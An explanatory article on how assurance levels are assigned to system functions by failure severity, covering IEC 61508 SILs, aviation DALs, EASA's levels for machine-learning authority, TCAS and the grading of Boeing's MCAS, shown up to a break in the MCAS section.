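# Assigning assurance levels to AI functions by the consequences of their failure

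## What an assurance level is and how it is set

An assurance level is a grade that engineers give to a function of a technical system according to the harm that could follow if the function failed. A function is a task the system performs in its setting, such as closing a valve or recommending a dose. Before anyone relies on the function, its developers must show how they wrote and reviewed the requirements, how thoroughly they tested it and who checked their work. The grade determines how much evidence and rigour they must show. Aviation, nuclear power, railways, weapons, process plants and medical devices all have such schemes. Thorough checking is expensive, so engineers use the grades to direct most of it to functions whose failure could kill someone.

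The most general scheme is IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Aviation similarly uses five development assurance levels, A to E.

### From a function to its grade

A controller that reads the pressure in a chemical reactor and shuts the feed valve when the pressure passes a limit performs an actuating function, because its output changes the equipment without a person approving each action. Software that monitors the same pressure but only displays a recommendation to shut the valve performs an advisory function, because nothing happens until an operator acts. IEC 61508 can apply to either. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists both emergency shut-down systems and decision support tools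 whose wrong results may affect safety among the standard's possible applications.

Analysts begin by asking how the function could fail. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, gives the usual prompts, including "none", "too little", "too late" and "opposite". For the reactor, "none" means the valve stays open while the pressure climbs. Shutting the valve when nothing is wrong is also a failure, and *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that a shutdown in the wrong situation can itself be dangerous.

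The next step is to identify the hazard each failure creates. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, here an over-pressurised vessel with people nearby. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that writers on AI often confuse hazard with risk, which combines the severity of a hazard with its probability. Severity is how bad the credible harm would be, judged before any reduction for safeguards. If the vessel bursts, that might be several deaths. The worse the harm, the more rarely people will tolerate it, and the higher the SIL. The SIL then leads to tables of development measures, and Adler and Klaes note that engineers may choose different combinations of these measures for the same level.

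The grade applies to the function, not the equipment (IEC guidance, reproduced in Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*). One controller can perform a SIL 3 function as well as functions that need no SIL.

Each level also has a numerical failure target. For functions that are rarely needed, which Omron defines as no more than once a year, the target is the average probability that the function fails when needed. For functions in frequent or constant use, it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The target ranges below follow the glossary of itemis, a software company.

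| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, if in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

IEC 61508 does not dictate how to choose the level for a given function, but where the analysts have numbers the arithmetic is short. Suppose the reactor's pressure rises dangerously once in 10 years, and the tolerable frequency of a burst vessel is once in 20,000 years. The relation, as set out in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, is

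accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

so the shutdown function may fail with a probability of at most (1/20,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.0005, or one time in 2,000. That falls in the SIL 3 band. If a burst vessel would only spoil a batch, and the owners could live with one every 200 years, the same sum would give 0.05 and SIL 1.

The multiplication is valid only if a function and the safeguard meant to catch its failure are independent, meaning that no single fault can disable both. If one broken sensor gives a false reading to both the ordinary pressure control and the shutdown function, the shutdown function fails just when it is needed, and the calculated risk is far too low.

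The demand rate needs as much scrutiny. IET warns that an AI component elsewhere in the plant may increase the demands on a safety system. If a learned pressure controller let the pressure run away every year instead of every ten, the permitted probability of failure would drop to 0.00005, which is SIL 4. The rate can also fall. If the analysts assume that an operator will notice nine dangerous rises in ten and shut the valve by hand, the function faces a demand only once a century, the permitted probability rises to 0.005, and SIL 2 is enough. The software and the possible deaths are unchanged, but the grade is lower because the analysts expect a person to notice the failure and correct it in time. This is called credit for human response.

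### Random and systematic failure

A failure probability of 0.0005 is easy to interpret for the valve and its wiring. Parts wear out, manufacturers record how often, and engineers add up the rates. These are random failures. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that they come from flaws in the specification, design or training and recur whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer entered the pressure limit in the wrong unit, the controller will miss every dangerous rise, and so will a second identical controller. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two strands of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Maintenance does not prevent such failures, so someone has to change the design.

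Hardware and software failures are less distinct than they seem. Roger Short, in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, observes that hardware also breaks for definite physical reasons, and that a software failure is unexpected to an operator who doesn't know about the defect. The two kinds of failure differ in how well anyone can predict their probability and in which defences work against them.

Adler and Klaes explain that the standards apply the numbers in the table only to random hardware faults and class every software fault as systematic. The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failure. It still allows developers to claim the target figure for a function if they have met all the requirements, and it bases its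 requirements against systematic faults on "experience and judgement" from industry. By contrast, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes two standards from other fields, the American military's MIL-STD-882E and the aviation software standard DO-178C, which both caution against giving software a failure probability in the way engineers do for hardware.

### Why testing cannot supply the number

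An alternative is to measure the software's failure rate by testing, which is at least conceivable for the reactor. About 6,000 trial demands without a failure would give 95% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 0.0005. But the trials must be a random sample of the conditions the function will meet in use, the test rig must reproduce those conditions, and something must judge every result correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, regard this as very demanding even for a target of one failure in a thousand.

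Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a system meets the strictest requirements. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner to be so unlikely that none occurs in the working life of all aircraft of its type, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If engineers know nothing else about a system, n hours without failure support only an even chance of another n hours without failure. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

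Testing alone cannot justify certifying an aircraft. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the rest of the justification comes from reviewers, who study how the developers specified and built the system until they have good grounds to think it contains few faults or none. If they become 95% confident of that, the same n hours of failure-free testing support a prediction of roughly 10n more failure-free hours, by a method called conservative Bayesian inference. A new aircraft also does not need evidence covering its whole lifetime before it enters service. If the small early fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin with, and each failure-free year of service then supports the prediction for the next.

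This is a good argument, and probably the best available for prescribing rigour in place of a measured rate. Its acknowledged drawbacks are that early passengers bear more risk than later ones and that the future has to resemble the past. It also depends on that 95% figure being justified.

### Whether more rigour means fewer failures

The evidence here is thin. *Software SILs*, an article in the newsletter of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, denies any technical basis for linking the recommended software techniques to the failure rate a SIL implies, and says the link holds at best on average. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, written at NASA after a 2014 workshop on this question, found "little compelling evidence" that the software safety standards work overall. For aviation, *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) found no public figures on the defect rate of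 software built to the strictest of the five levels, or on any difference between the levels. One comparison it cites, based on automated inspection of program code, found no significant difference in anomalies between the top two. Short points out that the railway software standard prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 2, although the failure rates for the two levels in each pair differ by a factor of ten.

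Defenders point to the safety record. In April 2014, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, *The Efficacy of DO-178B* reported that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure. This was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Short tried to estimate how often SIL 4 railway equipment causes accidents. European on-board train-control units and four makes of interlocking (the equipment that stops signals from sending trains into conflict) had together run for about 710 million hours at SIL 4 without causing an accident. Assuming one accident, to be cautious, gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, near the strict end of the SIL 4 band. But a SIL limits unsafe failures, and most of those harm nobody, so counting accidents misses them. Almost no data on unsafe failures have been published, and Short knew of two or three such failures at first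 hand.

Graydon and Holloway do not accept the argument from history. Developers who follow the standard may write safe software because they are careful, not because the standard makes it safe. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would go on building acceptably safe software without the standards. A standard that worked for older systems may also work badly for more complex or more autonomous ones. Short's figures make it hard to believe that SIL 4 signalling is dangerous, but they don't include a comparison with similar equipment built to SIL 2 measures. That comparison is needed to judge whether a grading scheme works.

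*Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) offers a more modest defence, which treats assurance as the reduction of uncertainty. A higher level removes more doubt than a lower one but need not deliver any particular failure rate. The paper considers it infeasible to establish a direct link between standards and safety, because results also depend on skill, management and tools, and because companies interpret the same text differently. This defence holds despite the lack of data, but under it the numbers in the table no longer apply to software.

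Even perfect rigour might focus on the less troublesome defects. DO-178C is about whether software meets its requirements, but Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that defects in the requirements cause more trouble than defects in the code.

### A learned model as a black box

A learned model takes its behaviour from training data rather than from rules written line by line. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) argues that this does not change the SIL, because hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box. The analyst considers the information going in, the equipment the system drives, and the consequences of a wrong output. If the reactor's controller used a neural network, a burst vessel would still kill the same people. The same analysis therefore gives the same SIL, and only the rules for showing that the system meets it may differ.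 By this reasoning, a nursing robot that gives medicine surely needs a SIL. Whether speech recognition needs one depends on how the rest of the system uses the words.

This seems right wherever the model has a settled function. It helps less with a general-purpose model, one that can perform many functions chosen after its developers built it, because there is no particular consequence to grade until someone decides how the model will be used. Khlaaf argues that without a defined range of operating conditions, such models have so many possible uses that their risk is intractable to evaluate.

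Meeting an assurance level is harder than setting it. Braband and Schäbe propose counting the model's errors toward the limit on random failures. At SIL 1 the total probability of failure on demand may not exceed 0.1, so an engineer might allot 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm. The algorithm's share must cover α + 2γ, where α is the probability of a dangerous misclassification and γ allows for the chance that the training sample gave misleading estimates. Values of α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125 would use the whole share. At SIL 4 the limit for hardware and algorithm together is 0.0001. Their worked example, which they call academic, is a classifier that sorts objects by a single measurement with a known type of distribution.

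These errors are hard to call random, because a trained model whose parameters no longer change will typically repeat its mistake each time the same input returns, as in a systematic failure. Chance affects which inputs arrive. The budget is therefore only as reliable as the match between the training data and the conditions of use, and Braband and Schäbe themselves insist on representative data and a similar environment.

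Adler and Klaes doubt that the scheme can be applied to AI at all. In 2022 they put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand. That is far too high for SIL 4, though the lower end of the range would fit SIL 1 or even SIL 2. Their other objection applies at every level. Measures for AI ought to be as effective as the conventional measures at the same SIL, but the standards never state how effective the conventional ones are. Adler and Klaes would replace the tables with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough.

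Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers arrive at a learned model by experiment and its workings are opaque, so reviewers cannot examine the design well enough to gain the prior confidence that would make a feasible amount of testing sufficient. They would surround the model with simpler, conventionally engineered guards and place little trust in the model itself. Braband and Schäbe similarly conclude that anyone who wants to avoid an extensive assessment of the AI must either use it where failure has no critical consequence or have a simple conventional system of the required SIL check its decisions and block the dangerous ones. On the reactor, that system could be a pressure switch that shuts the valve regardless of the model's output.

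The 2025 draft of the standard would partly cover AI software, which it sorts into technology classes drawn from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The standard would apply directly to class I and, with additional requirements, to class II. For class III, the draft offers a SIL only for the hardware that runs the software. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC had not yet published it.

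Braband and Schäbe are much less strict about advice. They write that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. By the reactor's figures, this is a large concession. Suppose the advisory software fails to recommend a shutdown in one dangerous rise out of ten, a failure rate at the upper limit for SIL 1. The plant then meets its target of one burst vessel in 20,000 years only if the operator always follows correct advice and, when the advice is missing, shuts the valve unprompted 199 times out of 200.

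## Aircraft: assurance levels and Europe's levels of AI authority

Aircraft engineers assign a grade more directly than users of IEC 61508 do. They work out the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and its occupants, without estimating a demand rate. That effect determines the development assurance level (DAL), of which A is the strictest. Judging the effect is the hard part, because it often depends on what the pilots do next.

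### Functional hazard assessment

Engineers begin by listing what the aircraft has to do, such as "slow down on the ground", before anyone has chosen the computers that will do it. For each function, they ask how it could fail, in which phase of flight, and whether the crew would know. They call this a functional hazard assessment.

ARP4761, a guide to safety assessment from the engineering society SAE, uses braking as an example of how a warning can change the class of the same failure. If an aircraft loses all means of slowing down and the crew have no warning, it runs off the end of the runway at high speed, and the guide classes the failure as catastrophic. If a warning comes in time, the crew can pick a more suitable airport, alert the emergency services and prepare the passengers, and the class drops to hazardous.

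So aviation grading gives credit for human response at the first step, when assessors judge how severe a failure would be. European and American guidance for large aircraft allows this credit if the pilots could correct the failure in the time available, without neglecting other duties and without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing's MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, was graded partly on the assumption that pilots could correct a failure.

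The guidance defines five classes of failure. A catastrophic failure causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous failure greatly reduces safety margins, overloads the crew so badly that they cannot reliably do their tasks properly, or seriously injures or kills a small number of occupants. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's work, and may cause injuries. A minor failure is a nuisance that the crew can easily handle. A failure in the fifth class, such as a dead entertainment screen, has no effect on safety.

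Each class has a permitted probability and a DAL. For software, the DAL determines how many DO-178C objectives developers must meet.

| Worst effect of failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives | Objectives that need a separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ (for reference only) | D | 26 | 2 |
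| No safety effect | no limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from accident history and a round guess. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of those, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that rate, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The regulations also forbid any design in which a single failure, however improbable, would be catastrophic.

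### From level D to level A

At level D, developers mainly have to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, and they can treat much of its inside as a black box. Level C more than doubles the number of objectives. Developers must also write detailed requirements, review the design and the code against them, and run tests that execute every statement. Level B adds seven more objectives, including tests in which every decision in the code comes out both true and false.

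Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B. One requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program raises the spoilers when the wheels are spinning and the aircraft's weight is on them, the testers must show that the absence of either condition keeps the spoilers down. The other requires verifying any machine code that has no counterpart in the source code. Levels A and B differ more in who does the checking. Someone other than the author must verify 30 of the objectives at level A, compared with 18 at level B.

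All of this suits a program that people write line by line. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a few test images can exercise nearly all of its code while revealing little about which images it will misread.

Engineers assign levels first to functions and then to items, the pieces of hardware and software that perform them. An item can sometimes get a lower level than its function. If a catastrophe would require errors in two independent items at once, the SAE guideline ARP4754 lets developers build one to level A and the other to a level as low as C, provided an error in the second could do no worse than major harm by itself. They can also build both to level B.

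### A second scale, for authority

The severity of a failure does not indicate how much a system decides for itself, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has added a separate scale for that. EASA describes the scale in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, and published Issue 02 of the paper in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but manufacturers can use it to prepare for certification until formal rules exist.

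Level 1 covers advisory functions. The AI may help a person perceive more clearly (1A) or choose a decision or action (1B), but the person makes every decision and carries out every action. Actuating functions begin at Level 2, where the system can select and carry out actions automatically while a person oversees all of them and can override any of them at any time. EASA divides this level into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). At Level 3 the system has full authority. A person monitors it remotely at 3A, and nobody does at 3B.

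EASA requires every applicant to do a full analysis of the system's safety, security and ethical effects. Beyond that, the AI level determines which objectives apply, and the assurance level adjusts how demanding they are. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, mark some of the ethics objectives as applying from AI Level 1 and others only from Level 2.

A neural network that reads taxiway signs would need DAL C if its worst failure were classed as major. If it only shows the pilot what it has read, it is at Level 1. If it also steers the aircraft, with the pilot able to take over, it is at Level 2, and the developers must meet further objectives on how the pilot and the machine share control. They would also have to repeat the hazard assessment, because nobody now approves each turn, and the added authority can raise the DAL.

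A function with no authority can still need the highest assurance level, level A. An attitude display only shows the pilots whether the aircraft is banking or climbing. Yet the American guidance on electronic flight displays classes a false attitude reading on both pilots' main displays as catastrophic, because pilots in cloud have little else to go by and will fly the aircraft into the ground if they follow it. The display is therefore a level A function. In aviation, then, an advisory role lowers a function's level only if the crew have some other means of noticing an error and enough time to use it.

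### Limits on learned components

Under Issue 02, EASA will at first accept no items at DAL A or B inside an AI component that uses supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The highest level open to such a model is therefore C. For unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels, EASA will accept only level D. Equivalent limits apply to air traffic control.

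EASA's reasons are that it has little operational experience with the new methods and that nobody has yet established an acceptable way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. EASA replaces line-by-line checking with what it calls learning assurance, which is evidence that the training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model performs well enough on data not used in training. EASA considers the methods for bounding a model's performance on new data even less mature for unsupervised learning.

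Under the third restriction, developers may not lower the assurance level of any item inside the AI component. Without this rule, they might put two neural networks side by side, argue that the function fails only if both err at once, and build each to a lower level than the function requires. But two networks trained on similar data may well misread the same image, in which case their errors are not independent. EASA intends to revisit the rule once it has more experience.

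The ceiling at level C roughly matches the highest level reached in published demonstrations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to DAL C for selected applications, including classifying runway signs. It also cites a review that found no certification method sufficient at every level. Formal verification, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the system's architecture each satisfy only some of the objectives.

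EASA expects an industry standard to supply some of the missing methods. A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing one. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the standard was still a draft in early October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, which cover Levels 1 and 2 and are partly meant to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA said that the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be, so the proposal keeps the principle of a ceiling. It would also bar models from learning in service. Developers would have to retrain them offline and put each update through a controlled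 change process.

These are still proposals. The comment period closed in March 2026, but EASA had not yet published its responses when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) came out in September. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

The technical guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and to symbolic AI (which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge). Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected to approve no Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and Level 3B systems only in 2050.

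The proposed Issue 03 would also loosen the grading. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes a "net safety benefit" provision. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, a special EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one, though not for the most catastrophic failures or below a fixed minimum. Neither the blog post nor EASA's announcement mentions an end to the ban on learned components at levels A and B, but the provision could move some systems out of those levels. A collision-warning system whose worst failure is hazardous would ordinarily need level B. With the reduction it would need level C, where Issue 02 allows supervised learning.

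There is a reasonable case for this. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails, with no credit for accidents it prevents, and a strict assurance level can keep a useful warning system out of the cockpit. But the benefit does not make a wrong warning less harmful, and the lower level requires less evidence that wrong warnings will be rare. The benefit also has to be estimated. The blog post mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal flying to gather data. Such trials can show how often the system would have been right, but they are less informative about what crews will do once they depend on it.

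### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, disagrees with EASA about the second scale. It told Halldale that, at the technology's present stage, it would caution against rules that might grant AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings. By that standard, Level 2 already gives AI too much authority.

ECA and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots, argue in their December 2025 paper *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* that an AI system should present options and never a single fixed outcome. It should show how it arrived at them and how confident it is in each. The pilot should choose one or none, start any action, and be able to override any automation that the AI feeds. The pilots' main worry here is that if a pilot and a machine share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable,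 and the pilot might then do whatever best shifts the blame instead of what is safest. They also fear that pilots will rely too much on AI, and they point out that an AI system may make up solutions outside the conditions it was built for, without any sign that it has done so.

The pilots' objection is more about evidence than about authority. In the same paper, they ask only that AI have no more authority than any normal aircraft system, and ordinary autopilots have had the authority to fly aircraft for decades. The pilots say AI is different because nobody can trace how it reaches a decision. They consider such "black box" systems unsuitable for use on board, in air traffic control or in maintenance. This objection applies to an opaque adviser almost as much as to an opaque autopilot.

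In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) argued that the effort spent on assurance should be proportionate to both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It wrote that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. Demanding the same evidence from every application would delay those improvements, along with many uses whose failure would hardly matter. EASA insists that AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation, and it told Halldale that low-risk applications should advance faster while critical ones face stronger safeguards.

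For functions of low severity, EASA has the better argument. It is hard to see why a pilot must approve each radio frequency that software tunes if a wrong one causes a few seconds of silence. The pilots' caution is easier to justify for severe failures, but leaving the decision to the pilot gives less protection than it appears to. FOR-DEC AI, a system from Kairós Aeroespacial shown at EASA's conference in Cologne in September 2026, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Ryan reported that, according to Kairós, the pilot remains the decision-maker, which is close to what the pilots ask for. But if such a system left the nearest usable airport off its list, the pilot would still make the decision, but from the wrong options. EASA warned in its September paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advised authorities to ask whether the person's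 expected role is realistic when things go wrong.

### Tools whose output someone verifies

Much of aviation's AI will help engineers write software, inspect parts or prepare certification documents rather than run on aircraft. Engineers may have to qualify such a tool before relying on it, which means producing evidence that it is dependable. EASA's September paper proposes that a tool "may not require qualification" if people fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

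DO-178C already works in much the same way for conventional tools. Suppose an AI tool drafts flight software, and engineers review and test every line as if a colleague had written it. The tool needs no qualification, because its mistakes would have to get past all the usual checks. Now suppose another tool reads the finished code and reports no errors, so the engineers skip their own review. This tool also only produces text for people to read, but it needs qualification because it has replaced a safeguard.

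The exemption applies only if the output is verified both fully and independently. Spot checks are not full verification, since an inspector who looks again at one X-ray image in ten has verified only a tenth of the output. Independence is harder to achieve. A second copy of the same model would not count, and an engineer who reads the tool's answer before forming a view may not provide an independent check either. Full verification can also take nearly as much work as doing the task without the tool, which gives organisations a reason to check less thoroughly.

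EASA offers this exemption for tools that approved organisations use, because they can schedule time for checks and record who did them. A pilot who receives advice in flight can seldom check it in a comparable way.

### Collision-avoidance advisories

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) shows how uninformative the label "advisory" can be. This conventional software is on nearly all airliners. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will come closest. If a collision threatens, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb, and coordinates with the other aircraft's equipment so that one climbs while the other descends. In the basic installation, the pilot flies the maneuver, and by EASA's definitions a version built with machine learning would belong at Level 1.

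In practice pilots have to follow TCAS advisories. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, states that "immediate and correct crew response to TCAS advisories is essential", and that a crew that does not respond takes on responsibility. International rules require pilots to follow the advisory even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows the danger of following the controller instead. One crew received a TCAS advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's order to descend. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

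The designers of TCAS assume that a pilot will begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds. That leaves scarcely any time to check whether the advice is right, and the training discourages hesitation. An analyst who grades the function can therefore hardly count on a pilot to notice a wrong advisory. Certifiers generally treat an undetected wrong advisory as a hazardous failure, which calls for level B. Losing the system completely is less serious if the crew knows about it, because TCAS is a backup to air traffic control and to the pilots' own lookout. Airlines may fly for a limited number of days with it out of order.

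The FAA's circular *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017) is for applicants seeking approval of the equipment, while its *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) covers how crews use it. Neither circular alone is enough to grade the function, because the harm a wrong advisory can do depends on how firmly the operating rules require pilots to follow it.

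Some Airbus aircraft already let the autopilot fly the resolution advisory while the pilots watch, ready to take over. On EASA's scale, this would move a learned version from Level 1 to Level 2, although the advice and the harm from a wrong climb would be much the same. Issue 02 would exclude the learned version at both levels, because it bans level B items whether they advise the pilots or fly the aircraft.

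## Boeing's MCAS: a grade that rested on the pilots' response

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), part of the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, ran on rules written by engineers and was not AI. Its history is an unusually well-documented case of credit for human response. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as moderate in severity because it expected pilots to correct it within seconds. The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019 killed 346 people. MCAS followed its rules on both flights.

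### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines, larger than those of earlier 737s, made its nose tend to rise when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. MCAS countered the tendency by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so it was an actuating function. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, add in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash that MCAS made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

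Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which move the same stabiliser. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. To stop it for good, they had to disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches. They then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

### Why Boeing graded the failure as major

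In late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, Boeing tested uncommanded MCAS movements on pilots in a simulator. For normal flight, Boeing classed the failure as major, the middle of the five severity classes.

For more extreme manoeuvres, Boeing classed the same failure as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by JATR, a panel from NASA and ten aviation authorities, describes how Boeing met that limit. Boeing put the probability that an aircraft would be in that part of its flight range at one in a thousand, so the system itself could have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, ten times the limit for a major failure. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of safety calculation.

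The major grade depended on four assumptions, which American accident investigators set out in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The first was that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could override it with the normal controls. The others were that they would not need exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away any heavy force on the control column, and would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

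Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, taking one second to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

JATR found no studies to support the four seconds. The FAA had written the figures for test pilots, who have to wait that long before correcting a failure they know is coming, and manufacturers seem to have used them to predict how quickly ordinary crews would respond. The three-second part dates back decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The panel cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the abnormal event.

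### What the grade did not require

Boeing did not have to examine a major failure as closely as a hazardous one. According to KNKT, Boeing therefore performed no fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Boeing also did not have to perform a failure modes and effects analysis, which traces what happens if each part fails. KNKT believed that this second analysis would have exposed MCAS's dependence on a single part.

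The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight. KNKT wrote that Boeing could have considered using both, but that the "major" classification did not require it.

A hazardous grade might not have forced Boeing to add a second sensor on failure rates alone. From the MAX's short time in service, KNKT estimated one sensor failure per million hours, which is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. But that estimate comes from a single failure. Boeing's longer record for the 737 has 25 stall warnings, mostly from faulty sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly the hazardous limit. A catastrophic grade would have forced Boeing to add the sensor, because of the ban on catastrophic single failures.

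Boeing studied sensor failures at the level of the whole aircraft, but JATR found that it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor is lost and the other is wrong. Boeing already regarded that combination as catastrophic and had shown it to be sufficiently improbable, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. A single wrong sensor is much more likely, but nobody assessed what effect it could have once MCAS was added.

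### More authority, same grade

Flight tests then showed that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at low speed, and left the high-speed limit almost unchanged. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected movements of 2.5 degrees would take it as far as it can go.

Boeing revisited the hazard assessment and kept the grade at major, reasoning that a given stabiliser movement is more dangerous at high speed, where little had changed. Accounts of the testing contradict each other, even within KNKT's report. According to one passage, pilots tried the full low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it minor. According to another, the simulator tests never let the stabiliser move the full 2.5 degrees.

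Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. They decided that this was no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the pilots would trim the aircraft back each time. This assumption justified the original grade and removed the main reason to reconsider it.

JATR found that Boeing last updated the formal safety assessment for revision C of the software requirements, although revision D added the low-speed function and the aircraft entered service with revision E. Boeing told FAA flight-test staff about the change and described it in another document, but KNKT thought that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about it.

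### What the crews faced

In the simulator, Boeing had produced the failure by moving the stabiliser directly. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop, but did not get the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, according to the NTSB, the captain's control column began shaking at take-off to warn of a stall, and kept shaking. Alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. MCAS activated only after the crew had retracted the flaps.

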